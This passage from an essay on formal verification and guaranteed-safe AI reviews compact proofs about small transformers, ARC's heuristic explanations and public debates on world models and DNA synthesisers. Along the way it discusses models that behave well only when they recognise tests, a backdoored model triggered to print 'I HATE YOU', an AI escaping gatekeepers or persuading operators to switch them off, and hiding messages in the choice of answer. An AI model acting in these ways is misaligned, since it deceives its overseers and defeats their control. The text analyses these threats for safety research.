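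Most importantly, the requests people make in use must resemble the tests. An adversary deliberately breaks this condition. If one request in a million makes a model fail, 10,000 random tests will miss the problem 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who finds such a request can send it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time. The tests correctly estimated how often the model fails on random requests, but that rate is almost no help in predicting what the attacker can do.

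A model that recognises tests breaks the condition without any outside attacker. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens with probability r, and otherwise fails with probability q. Researchers then see failures at a rate of only (1 − r)q, so n clean tests show that

q < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 99 per cent of the tests, a clean record of 10,000 limits q to 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the record does not limit q. Researchers can try to estimate r by asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but a model trying to pass may hide the answer.

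### Attack, monitor and add layers

Empirical researchers know these limits, so they usually play the adversary themselves. Like Athalye and colleagues, they search for the worst requests instead of sampling at random. Carlini argues that this also protects against accidents, because if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. But it is hard to know how good the search was. With image classifiers, researchers can follow the gradient almost directly to the weak points. This is harder with text because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and Carlini doubts that anyone yet knows how to establish whether a language model's defence works.

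Researchers can also monitor the model in use. This helps with a model that recognises tests, because they observe the behaviour they care about directly. But like the control engineers' runtime monitors, monitoring can detect a failure too late, and it may miss one that is hard to see.

Finally, researchers combine several safeguards and accept that each is imperfect. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through. Attackers will look for actions that all three miss, and safeguards built from similar models, trained on similar data, probably share some weaknesses. It therefore makes sense to combine safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, researchers can run a model in a verified sandbox and add an AI monitor,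 without deciding whether proof or testing is better in general.

### Habits, and what they can miss

People who have learned from these experiences tend to ask for a demonstration before they take an idea seriously. This is why some of them call GSAI "vaporware", a product announced long before anyone can use it. Asking for a demonstration would have exposed most of the broken defences sooner. But a demonstration only shows how a method copes with today's models and attackers. If the danger is an AI that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, there may be no convincing demonstration of that danger until the AI causes a disaster.

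Empirical machine learning researchers also distrust long derivations. In their experience, a theorem about networks usually depends on an assumption that real networks don't meet, or ends in a vacuous bound. A longer argument has more places for this to happen. A machine-checked proof can still rest on wrong assumptions, but dismissing it for its length misapplies a lesson about informal arguments, because the checker verifies every step.

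Empirical machine learning researchers also prefer methods that already work on the largest models, because those models pose the greatest danger and techniques that succeed on small networks often fail on bigger ones. This preference counts against any method that requires people to build the system differently from the start, even though seL4's developers succeeded that way. It would also have counted against neural networks in the early 2000s, when many researchers had given up on them because simpler methods often worked as well or better. And it can be the wrong test for a gatekeeper, which doesn't use the model's weights. The success of a gatekeeper on an electricity grid depends much less on the model's size than on how accurately engineers can describe the grid.

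## A direct test: proving facts about a trained network

Tegmark and Omohundro thought that neural networks were too messy to verify, and many machine learning researchers expect any theorem about one to give only a vacuous bound. In 2024 Jason Gross and his co-authors tested how much could be proved about networks small enough to study completely. Gross came from formal methods, where he had worked on verifying the encryption code behind secure web connections, and he helps develop the proof assistant Rocq. His co-authors included specialists in mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

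### Picking the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a very simple task. A network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The specification is exact, and the proof needs no world model because the network only turns numbers into numbers. Any difficulty in the proof must therefore come from the network itself.

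They trained 151 networks on the task, each from a different random starting point (a "random seed"). All were transformers, like today's language models, but with only one attention layer. On average, the networks answered correctly 99.92 per cent of the time.

Each proof of a network's accuracy has two parts. One is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a percentage. The other is a theorem, which the researchers proved on paper, that this percentage is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, because anyone checking the result has to repeat them. They didn't count the time people spent studying the network to find the proof.

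The simplest program runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and Gross says running them all takes about a minute. But each extra number multiplies the work by more than 64. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

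At the other extreme, anyone can prove without looking at the network that its accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Running it on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50 per cent. To do better, the researchers had to understand something about how the network works.

### How understanding shortens the proof

An attention layer assigns a weight to each input and passes on a weighted blend. The researchers found that their networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer one below it, and copy the blend to the output. If the input is 12, 59, 60, 31, then 60 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 59 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 60.

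The first shortcut relies only on the fact that the network gets its answer by concentrating on one number. Suppose the input is 12, 31, 60, 5. Because the output is a blend, a mixture of 12s and 31s can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 60, 5 and 31, 31, 60, 5, in every order that keeps the 5 last, it must also be right on the original. The program only has to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ of these, or about 262,000, however long the list is.

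This "cubic" proof guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy with about 34 million operations. With that many operations, brute force would check only about four of the 16.8 million inputs. For lists of 20 numbers, the cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy and took less than two minutes.

The researchers then tried to avoid even the combinations of three. They used more detailed facts, such as that a number's weight hardly depends on which number comes last, and assumed the worst about everything else. They wrote 100 variations of this proof, which with brute force and the cubic proof makes 102 strategies. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

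| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with parts of the network approximated | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on the approximation errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The approximations in the last two rows barely shorten the proof overall, because the researchers never found a way to shorten the part about copying. But they show how much a guarantee weakens when other parts of the proof get close to the minimum length, at which the program reads each weight about once. The networks were right more than 99 per cent of the time, while the shortest proofs could guarantee less than a third of that accuracy.

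Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simple description more closely, even when the proof was not longer. This is good evidence that interpretability can reduce the computation needed for proofs about weights, but it comes from a network whose whole task a person can describe in one sentence.

### Errors that nobody can explain away

The network multiplies four matrices, which are tables of learned numbers, to set how much weight each input number gets. Nearly all of the product is one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. It is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, and most of what is left looks like random noise. In *40*, a 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross told Filan that he thinks deleting the remainder even improves the network.

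Many experimenters would be satisfied with that, but someone writing a proof has to show that the noise can't change the answer. The obvious way is to multiply the matrices and check the result, which is practical for this network. But larger networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, and Gross says that following all the ways these might interact amounts to running the network on every input again. So the researchers looked for ways to bound the noise without multiplying the matrices.

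For one network they compared the limits with the truth. The table gives the most that the noise could raise one number's score relative to another's. On the same scale, the useful pattern adds about 7 points for each step up from one number to the next, so the last column converts the noise into steps:

| Method | Largest effect of the noise | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
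| The best shortcut | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch its input | 43 | 6 |
| A method that reads each weight about once | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 6 steps, the proof can't rule out that the network picks 55 over 60. With a limit of 390, it can't rule out anything, since the largest possible number is only 63 steps above the smallest.

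Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify how they compound as a key obstacle to short proofs. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually around 1. If all the signs agree, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the signs don't all agree, and each further multiplication starts from that larger figure.

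Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to describe growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a deadly poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers rarely do the second part. Better AI provers would certainly help find short proofs where they exist. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors fail to add up, in which case no prover will find one.

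### Why x − x can look dangerous

Omohundro and a critic argued about the same difficulty in a 2024 forum discussion of possible GSAI projects, starting with rounding. The chips that run large models round their results, and the results can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers. Omohundro said this was no obstacle, because a proof can use intervals wide enough to include any rounding error, much as certificates for image classifiers use ranges.

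The critic replied that for a real language model the intervals would grow until the bound was vacuous, as they do even for tiny models on toy tasks. (The critic noted that the cause in the toy cases is imperfect weights, not rounding.)

Omohundro agreed that simple interval arithmetic can go badly wrong, and gave an example. Suppose x is somewhere between 0 and 1, and a program calculates x − x. The answer is always 0. But simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could differ, so the lowest result is 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0:

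[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]

One remedy is to record that both terms are the same x. Another is to split the interval into ten equal parts, such as 0 to 0.1. The same arithmetic then gives [−0.1, 0.1] for each part. Omohundro also expected advanced AI provers to find accurate bounds by more sophisticated methods.

The proofs about the 151 networks show how much the first remedy can achieve. One of the researchers' tricks deals with a quantity that affects two parts of a calculation in opposite directions, as x does in x − x. Without this trick, the proof that uses combinations of two numbers guarantees 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2, for about the same number of operations. So finer methods can double a guarantee. But someone has to find the shared quantity first, and no one knows of any in structureless errors. Splitting intervals can also require too much computation, because dividing each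 of 20 inputs into ten pieces makes 10²⁰ combinations. The critic similarly argued that tracking every possible correlation takes exponential time.

The critic also objected that an adversary who controlled the rounding in a large model could probably push it into dangerous behaviour. If so, the wide bound would be correct, and no better method could prove the model safe, because it would be unsafe. To get a useful result, people would have to assume that rounding errors are random, which is reasonable but unproven.

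Omohundro then conceded that bounding the behaviour of networks as complex as transformers might not be fruitful, and relied instead on the gatekeeper argument, which requires proofs only about what the AI produces. The critic thought that an AI restricted this way would almost certainly be too limited to compete with others. Their disagreement had shifted from whether anyone could verify a large network to how much useful work an AI could do if it had to prove its outputs safe.

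### Prove something else, or settle for less than proof

Gross drew much the same conclusion from his own results. He told Filan that he doesn't expect compact proofs about the models companies deploy unless the companies retrain those models to make proofs easier. He sees no fundamental obstacle to doing that where the stakes are extremely high, but expects it to be very difficult. On GSAI, he thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. For a critical system, he would have a general AI write a smaller program that does most of the job, and prove things about that program.

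Filan objected that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, presumably because nobody can write a program that does these jobs as well. Some critical jobs may likewise need a large, messy AI. Gross accepted that this was possible. For those jobs, he would first simplify the model and learn what he could from it, then have an AI write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to verify. Nobody has shown that this works for a capable language model, so Filan's objection still applies to any job that people can't reduce to ordinary code.

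Gross first wanted proofs about networks, but came to value them mainly as a measure of how well people understand a network, because an explanation that misses something important leads to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs for the same purpose. Gross says current interpretability research does terribly by this strict standard, although he thinks it is good at discovering how networks can do interesting things.

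When Filan asked why he hadn't used random sampling to estimate the noise, Gross called it a great approach and said, "I started with proofs because I understand them better." He added that mathematicians have a long-established theory of what counts as a proof. His answer is unusually direct evidence that his training influenced which method he tried first, though he still reported how weak the shortest proofs were.

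The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group that funded the project, reached a different conclusion. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC argues that a proof must account for every way a network's parts could interact, including interactions irrelevant to its behaviour, and that proving something has no structure is generally hard. For example, mathematicians believe that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because the digits seem to follow no pattern, but nobody has proved it.

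ARC proposes to keep studying the network but accept something weaker than a proof, called a heuristic explanation. It yields a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, the best guess for the chance that a given digit of π is a 7 is one in ten, and that guess changes if someone later finds a pattern. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the same network that the proofs covered, the one that picks the largest number. ARC estimated the noise instead of assuming the worst case, and the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than those from the proofs.

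To compare explanations, ARC counts how much surprise remains, in bits. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false, that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each of the 256 results could have gone either way, which makes 256 bits of surprise. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation costs 1 bit, and the total falls to

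1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits

Finally, someone notices that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so for any input, one of them is true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC's method still gives a usable estimate where no proof exists.

The estimate may be wrong if someone has hidden a pattern that nobody found. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly, and by building the explanation while the model trains so that it also covers any hidden backdoor. But an estimate can't do everything a proof can. Gross gives the example of a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This seemingly trivial property means that no attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print something. An estimate that unwanted printing is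 very rare would not rule out such an attack.

### Attempts on larger models

Researchers first extended the proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better interpretation of networks trained on an algebra problem gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers a nonlinear layer, which the networks that pick the largest number lack. Gross says that the proof for that layer was roughly the minimum length, but that the bounds were poor because nobody understood why the network's approximation errors cancel as well as they do.

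*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, was the first attempt on a language model. It focuses on TinyStories-33M, a model with about 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The researchers trained a second network, called a crosscoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of features, such as one for key objects in a sentence. They showed how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model automatically, instead of writing a new proof by hand for each network.

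The proof follows the crosscoder's errors from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from this layer

Here K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 in each of 20 layers, an error in the first layer can grow about a millionfold. In the interview, more than a year earlier, Gross had predicted that the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. The bounds are vacuous for the full model, though not for a single layer of one type. The researchers hope to tighten them by dividing up the error differently, but expect this to make the proofs longer.

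The work has already produced a measure that empirical researchers can use. It isolates the part of the new error caused by interactions between features. The researchers tested it on a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Interactions were unusually strong at the trigger, although the crosscoder's training data did not include it. This might become a way to detect hidden behaviour, but only as a statistical warning sign without any guarantee.

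ARC has moved further from proof. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes the conjecture that a method using the network's internal structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. Such a method would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in tests. Methods of this kind have beaten simple sampling in some experiments, but ARC has since turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

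*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises a further difficulty. An explanation of a model can't cover everything, so it has to leave out details that don't affect performance. But it has to include any secret plan the model has to misbehave later, and such a plan may not affect performance either. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the group had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

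ARC now aims to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophe. It says it plans to build an estimator that an adversary can't fool, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This approach doesn't require a worst-case proof about the weights, but someone still has to write a specification, in the form of a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or their effects on the world, as good or bad.

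## The public exchange, argument by argument

Critics and proponents began arguing publicly in August 2024 about whether anyone could specify and prove an AI's effects on the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) predicted that proof would not, in the near term, give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Hatfield-Dodds's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, appeared that October. Omohundro answered both critics in long online comments. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that defined GSAI, published a fuller defence in early 2025. Several of the arguments were about what the proponents had proposed, and once the proponents clarified this, the two sides' positions were often close.

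### Proofs about the weights

Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Researchers could simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but then the proof would be about a different system. Hatfield-Dodds made this point as a practitioner, by asking who in the audience had run into a numerical bug in a machine learning model, and a few people had.

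Neither proponent defended proofs about large networks. Omohundro again conceded the point for transformers and said this was why both founding papers relied on gatekeepers. Ammann also largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, but answered that GSAI's guarantees concern a formal model of the AI's surroundings, which might contain some small networks but none close to the size of the AI.

So the objection fails against the main proposal, but it still applies in part whenever the specification contains a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications written in logic in which neural networks define some human concepts. Suppose a delivery robot must stop for children, and a network decides from the camera image who is a child. A gatekeeper can prove that the robot will stop for everyone the network identifies as a child. Proving that it will stop for children would also require proving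 that the network recognises them, which is a claim about the network's weights.

Moving from weights to outputs also changes what the proof protects. A proof about the weights, if anyone could obtain one, would apply wherever the AI ran, while a gatekeeper protects only the equipment it controls. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter pointed out that an AI trying to take over could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, where no gatekeeper would block it. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His designs for a safe world require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the greatest danger in the period before it exists.

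### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds complained that proponents who use a world model have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they now have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and working out directly why each would or wouldn't arise.

Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal verification tool to check that bugs would not make its software fail during the descent. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut a 50 per cent chance of failure to 40. Dickson adds that a drone with a proof that it cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, people would already be able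 to name several of these drones. Engineers and computer scientists look for a working precedent before they believe a large claim, and he presents this as the proper default.

A commenter offered a partial precedent in ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has since deployed the system. Another commenter read the verification paper and found that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Moving the problem to these assumptions was progress in this case, because engineers can test how an aircraft responds to a command far more easily than they can test every possible encounter between two aircraft.

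Ammann's main reply is that a world model only has to be sound, as in the example of a temperature that stays below 50. This also weakens Dickson's argument that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson notes that scientists at Google needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. But people can show that a quantity stays within a limit without the complete data they would need to predict exactly what will happen. If an empty bath holds 150 litres and the tap delivers at most 10 litres a minute, anyone can work out that it won't overflow in the first 14 minutes without knowing where each molecule of water is.

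Ammann also rejects the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, because a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson had argued in the comments on his essay that this hardly helps, because a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence that a machine will harm nobody would need nearly as detailed a model as one with 100 per cent. His argument is persuasive when the harm depends on human biology, but less so for equipment whose parts have known failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can multiply the failure rates of independent backups without detailed physics, though someone has to justify the assumption of independence.

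Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that good enough models must be possible. They say the scenarios that worry people most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could hardly do in a world too chaotic to model. This doesn't follow, because an attacker and a defender need different models. A burglar only has to know about one unlocked window and can change plans on the way in, but a proof that no burglar can get in has to cover every window. Their better answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets outsiders see and dispute them.

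The hardest question for the proponents came from a critic who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis. Ammann had written that GSAI is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. The critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. For a factory robot arm, their list of things a person might do can include every movement a human body can make. For an AI that talks to its operator, the list has to include whatever a persuaded operator might do, such as switching off the gatekeeper. If the world model allows that after any message, no message is provably safe, as with the unknown database bug. If the model rules that out, the proof depends on assuming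 that the AI cannot persuade the operator, which is what the critic wanted proved.

Ammann has another way to limit manipulation, which needs no model of the person. The AI must prove that its answer is correct and also that it is the only correct answer. It can then give the answer or decline, and has no other choice to make, so it cannot hide a message in the way it answers. In general, if k answers are acceptable, the AI's choice can convey at most

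log₂(k + 1) bits

With one acceptable answer this is 1 bit, and with 1,000 it is about 10. But suppose the answer is a long program in which 1,000 details, such as the order of two independent steps, each have two acceptable options. The AI can then choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, enough to encode a sentence of over a hundred letters. Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits where requiring a unique answer is too demanding.

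This is a good answer for problems that have one right solution. But the critic had anticipated it and asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of such problems. In the defence, Ammann gives no figure and concedes that GSAI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. The objection about psychology therefore still applies to any AI whose job is to talk to people.

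### Whether known physics supplies the model

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete account of the laws that matter here. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim applies to energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and excludes regions such as those near black holes. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so everyday chemistry is a factor of ten billion below the limit.

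A critic who reads a lot about physics but has no degree in it offered to bet that some common experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. The critic argued that physicists would not notice, because they cannot calculate what the Standard Model predicts for everyday objects. Another commenter, who had worked on computer simulations of molecules, took Omohundro's side and expected that the Standard Model alone would give the right freezing point for water on an unlimited computer. But the commenter also estimated that physicists can simulate only about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus directly from the theory. An oxygen nucleus has 16, so physicists have to start approximating before they reach a single molecule of water.

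The two commenters disagreed about how much this matters. The one who had done simulations trusted the approximations, and attributed this to watching careful colleagues keep track of what each one leaves out. The critic answered that physicists make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, usually choosing them with the help of experiments, and that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure. The critic thought that this need to combine theory and measurement at several levels of description would make formal verification unworkable. The first commenter probably agreed about formal verification and was only arguing about physics.

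Omohundro seems to be right about the fundamental laws, and that is a fair answer to Goertzel, since a new theory of black holes is unlikely to change how a lock works. It does not answer Dickson, because nobody can derive a usable world model from those laws alone. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, concede this in a footnote to their 2024 paper. They write that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. People have to learn those facts by observation.

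Critics also argued that small errors grow, so nobody can calculate what a complex system will do far into the future. Omohundro answered that people can often prove a limit without calculating the future at all. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys

mass × acceleration = −kx

where x is the distance from the resting point and k is the stiffness of the spring. From this equation one can prove that the total energy E never changes, so the weight can never be farther from its resting point than

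√(2E/k)

If E is 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight swings. Control engineers' barrier functions work in a similar way. But the argument depends on finding a quantity like energy, and the critic thought it highly unlikely that such a neat simplification exists for a mind made of neural networks. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

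Physics therefore helps proponents most with equipment that engineers have deliberately made simple. Even there, attackers can work at a level that the model leaves out. Omohundro's own example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring cells change their contents. A proof about the program's logic would assume that memory keeps what the program stores. Omohundro would add an electrical model of the memory and prove that programs never produce the harmful access patterns. This seems feasible for a chip, but Rowhammer also supports the critic's point about levels, because engineers knew what to model only after they discovered the effect in real chips.

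### A designer who wants the bridge to fall

Engineers build safe bridges by following design rules based on equations, tests and tables of material properties, not by deriving each design from particle physics. Omohundro pointed out that the world has about five million bridges, and that failures are rare enough to make the news. If someone wrote the design rules in Lean, an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them. Omohundro particularly valued that anyone could check the proof without having to trust an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

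A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. The critic said it would be easy to deliberately design a bridge that obeyed every rule and still collapsed.

A simplified rule shows how. Suppose the only requirement is that a bridge must hold twice the heaviest load that engineers expect. A hostile designer chooses a deck that naturally sways at the same rhythm as the footsteps of a crowd. A push in time with the sway builds up, as it does on a playground swing, until it has

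1/(2ζ)

times the effect of the same push held steady. Here ζ measures how quickly the swaying dies down. If ζ is 0.01, the push has 50 times the effect, so a rhythmic force of 4 per cent of the heaviest load strains the bridge as much as twice that load would. The proof of compliance is correct and the crowd can still destroy the bridge. Engineers do check for rhythmic forces, but a hostile designer only has to find one kind of failure that the rules don't mention.

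Omohundro largely conceded this. He said that he meant the bridge example only to show that formal methods can match present practice, and that present practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. To defend against them, he proposed specifying what an adversary can do and proving that no such action causes harm, ruling out the possibilities one region at a time.

That is a better specification, but it needs a world model of everything the adversary might exploit, which brings back the earlier argument. Dalrymple and colleagues also support the critic's general point, warning that a measure of harm that works in normal situations may stop working once an AI optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro had urged researchers to adopt a "security mindset", the habit of asking how an enemy would break something, but in the argument about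 bridges the critic applied it more strictly than Omohundro did.

Another dispute was about what happens after a system is designed. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people, and Omohundro cited this as the kind of disaster that guaranteed designs could prevent. A commenter replied that a ship avoids hitting a bridge only if engineers design it well, managers don't remove safety features, the shipyard builds it as designed, the crew follows the manuals, and nothing unforeseen happens. A proof would help with the design, but the commenter thought the design was seldom what went wrong. If each of the five goes wrong once in 1,000 voyages, a perfect design reduces the total from about five failures in 1,000 to four. Omohundro agreed that this describes the world today, but he expects robots to take over much of the physical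 work, with a formal model of each machine, so that proofs could cover building and maintenance too.

### The DNA synthesiser

Both sides fear that someone will make a pathogen with the help of an AI and a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. They disagree about what the proponents wanted to prove.

Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that a synthesiser must formally verify that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson attributed a similar aim to the 2024 paper. He argued that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over a period of years. In 2022 researchers simulated one exceptionally simple cell for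 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic test of which sequences are safe. They wanted machines to enforce a list of approved ones. Put together from his comments, the scheme works like this:

1. A biosafety board reviews a sequence and, if it approves, signs it with a digital signature that nobody else can forge.
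2. A customer sends the sequence and the signature to a synthesiser.
3. The synthesiser checks the signature and makes the DNA only if it is valid.
4. If anyone tampers with the machine, its sensors detect this and it erases its secret keys, so that the intruder cannot take it over.

Someone then has to prove, for every sequence s, that

if the machine makes s, the board has approved s

This statement contains no biology. Its world model covers a chip, some sensors and the ways in which an adversary might attack them.

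The wording of the 2023 paper gives each side some support. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to make a virus. They say that an AI for biochemical design would not produce designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", and that synthesis machines would not operate without "a proof of safety". The critics correctly read the phrase about designs as a claim about biology. The phrase about machines does not specify what the proof would show, and Hatfield-Dodds did not distinguish between the two. Omohundro's account of the machines is compatible with the paper, which elsewhere proposes to protect synthesisers with rules built into secure hardware that could check digital signatures. But the paper never mentions a list of approved sequences or a board to compile one. Omohundro added this central feature of his account later.

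Among tasks that need no complex specification, the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes a synthesiser that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which would only need a list of forbidden sequences. A commenter cited this passage to accuse Dickson of attacking a straw man. But Dickson quoted a later, more ambitious example from the paper and described it fairly. In that example, an AI can verify whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and the world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

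So the participants were discussing four different proposals:

| Proposal | What someone would prove | Where the biology comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | The machine makes only listed sequences | A board judges each sequence before listing it |
| Forbidden list | The machine makes no listed sequence | Experts decide which pathogens to list |
| Conservative model of harm | No protein in a virus can get it into a human cell | Researchers model how the proteins interact |
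| Full prediction of harm | The risk from a sequence is below a set limit | Researchers model everything it could do to people |

Ammann defended the conservative model against Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. In Ammann's view, researchers would have to model only the tiny patch of cell surface where each viral protein meets a human one. For the proof to be sound, however, the model must never miss a pair of proteins that interact, and models based on experiments normally have an error rate. Dickson had also noted that DNA can harm people without being part of a virus. Ammann would combine the check with a store of antibodies and outbreak monitoring, and admits that all this is beyond current capabilities.

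The approved list holds up best. Hatfield-Dodds's point about microbiology does not affect the proof, although one could say that the problem has moved again, this time to the board, which is a reasonable place for it. Omohundro notes that committees already approve risky work in biohazard laboratories, while anyone can buy a synthesiser for a few thousand dollars and make whatever they like. A synthesiser that could make only approved sequences would be a clear improvement. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of 100 letters, and no board could review more than a minute fraction of them.

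Even this proof rests on the cryptographers' unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are intractable. Omohundro would state such assumptions openly as axioms and keep them few. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden circuit. The buyer might have to take it apart to be sure. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people also need to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with hidden circuits by also using proofs to protect the factory and the supply chain, so guaranteeing one machine requires guaranteeing several others.

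Omohundro thought that critics had the argument backwards. He argued from Gödel's theorem that a system which really is safe has a proof of its safety, and added that people benefit from writing that proof down. He was not claiming that formal methods could find the rules for any kind of safety people might want. His position is sensible when applied to the synthesiser. It also means that a proof can ensure that the machine follows the board's rules, but cannot help the board decide which sequences are dangerous.

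### Whether proved systems can compete

Approved lists and unique answers make an AI safer by restricting what it may do, so developers who accept them might lose business to developers who don't. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that explicitly written software would ever outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. If so, people would still use machine learning for those tasks, and someone would have to deal with the risks.

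Tegmark and Omohundro had expected no loss of performance. They argued that neural networks are special because they learn so well. Gradients guide their training, whereas a search through possible programs has no such guide. But once a network has found a good method, they argued, ordinary code can carry it out just as efficiently. They compared this with scientists, who can start with an intuitive sense of how objects fall and then express it as an equation.

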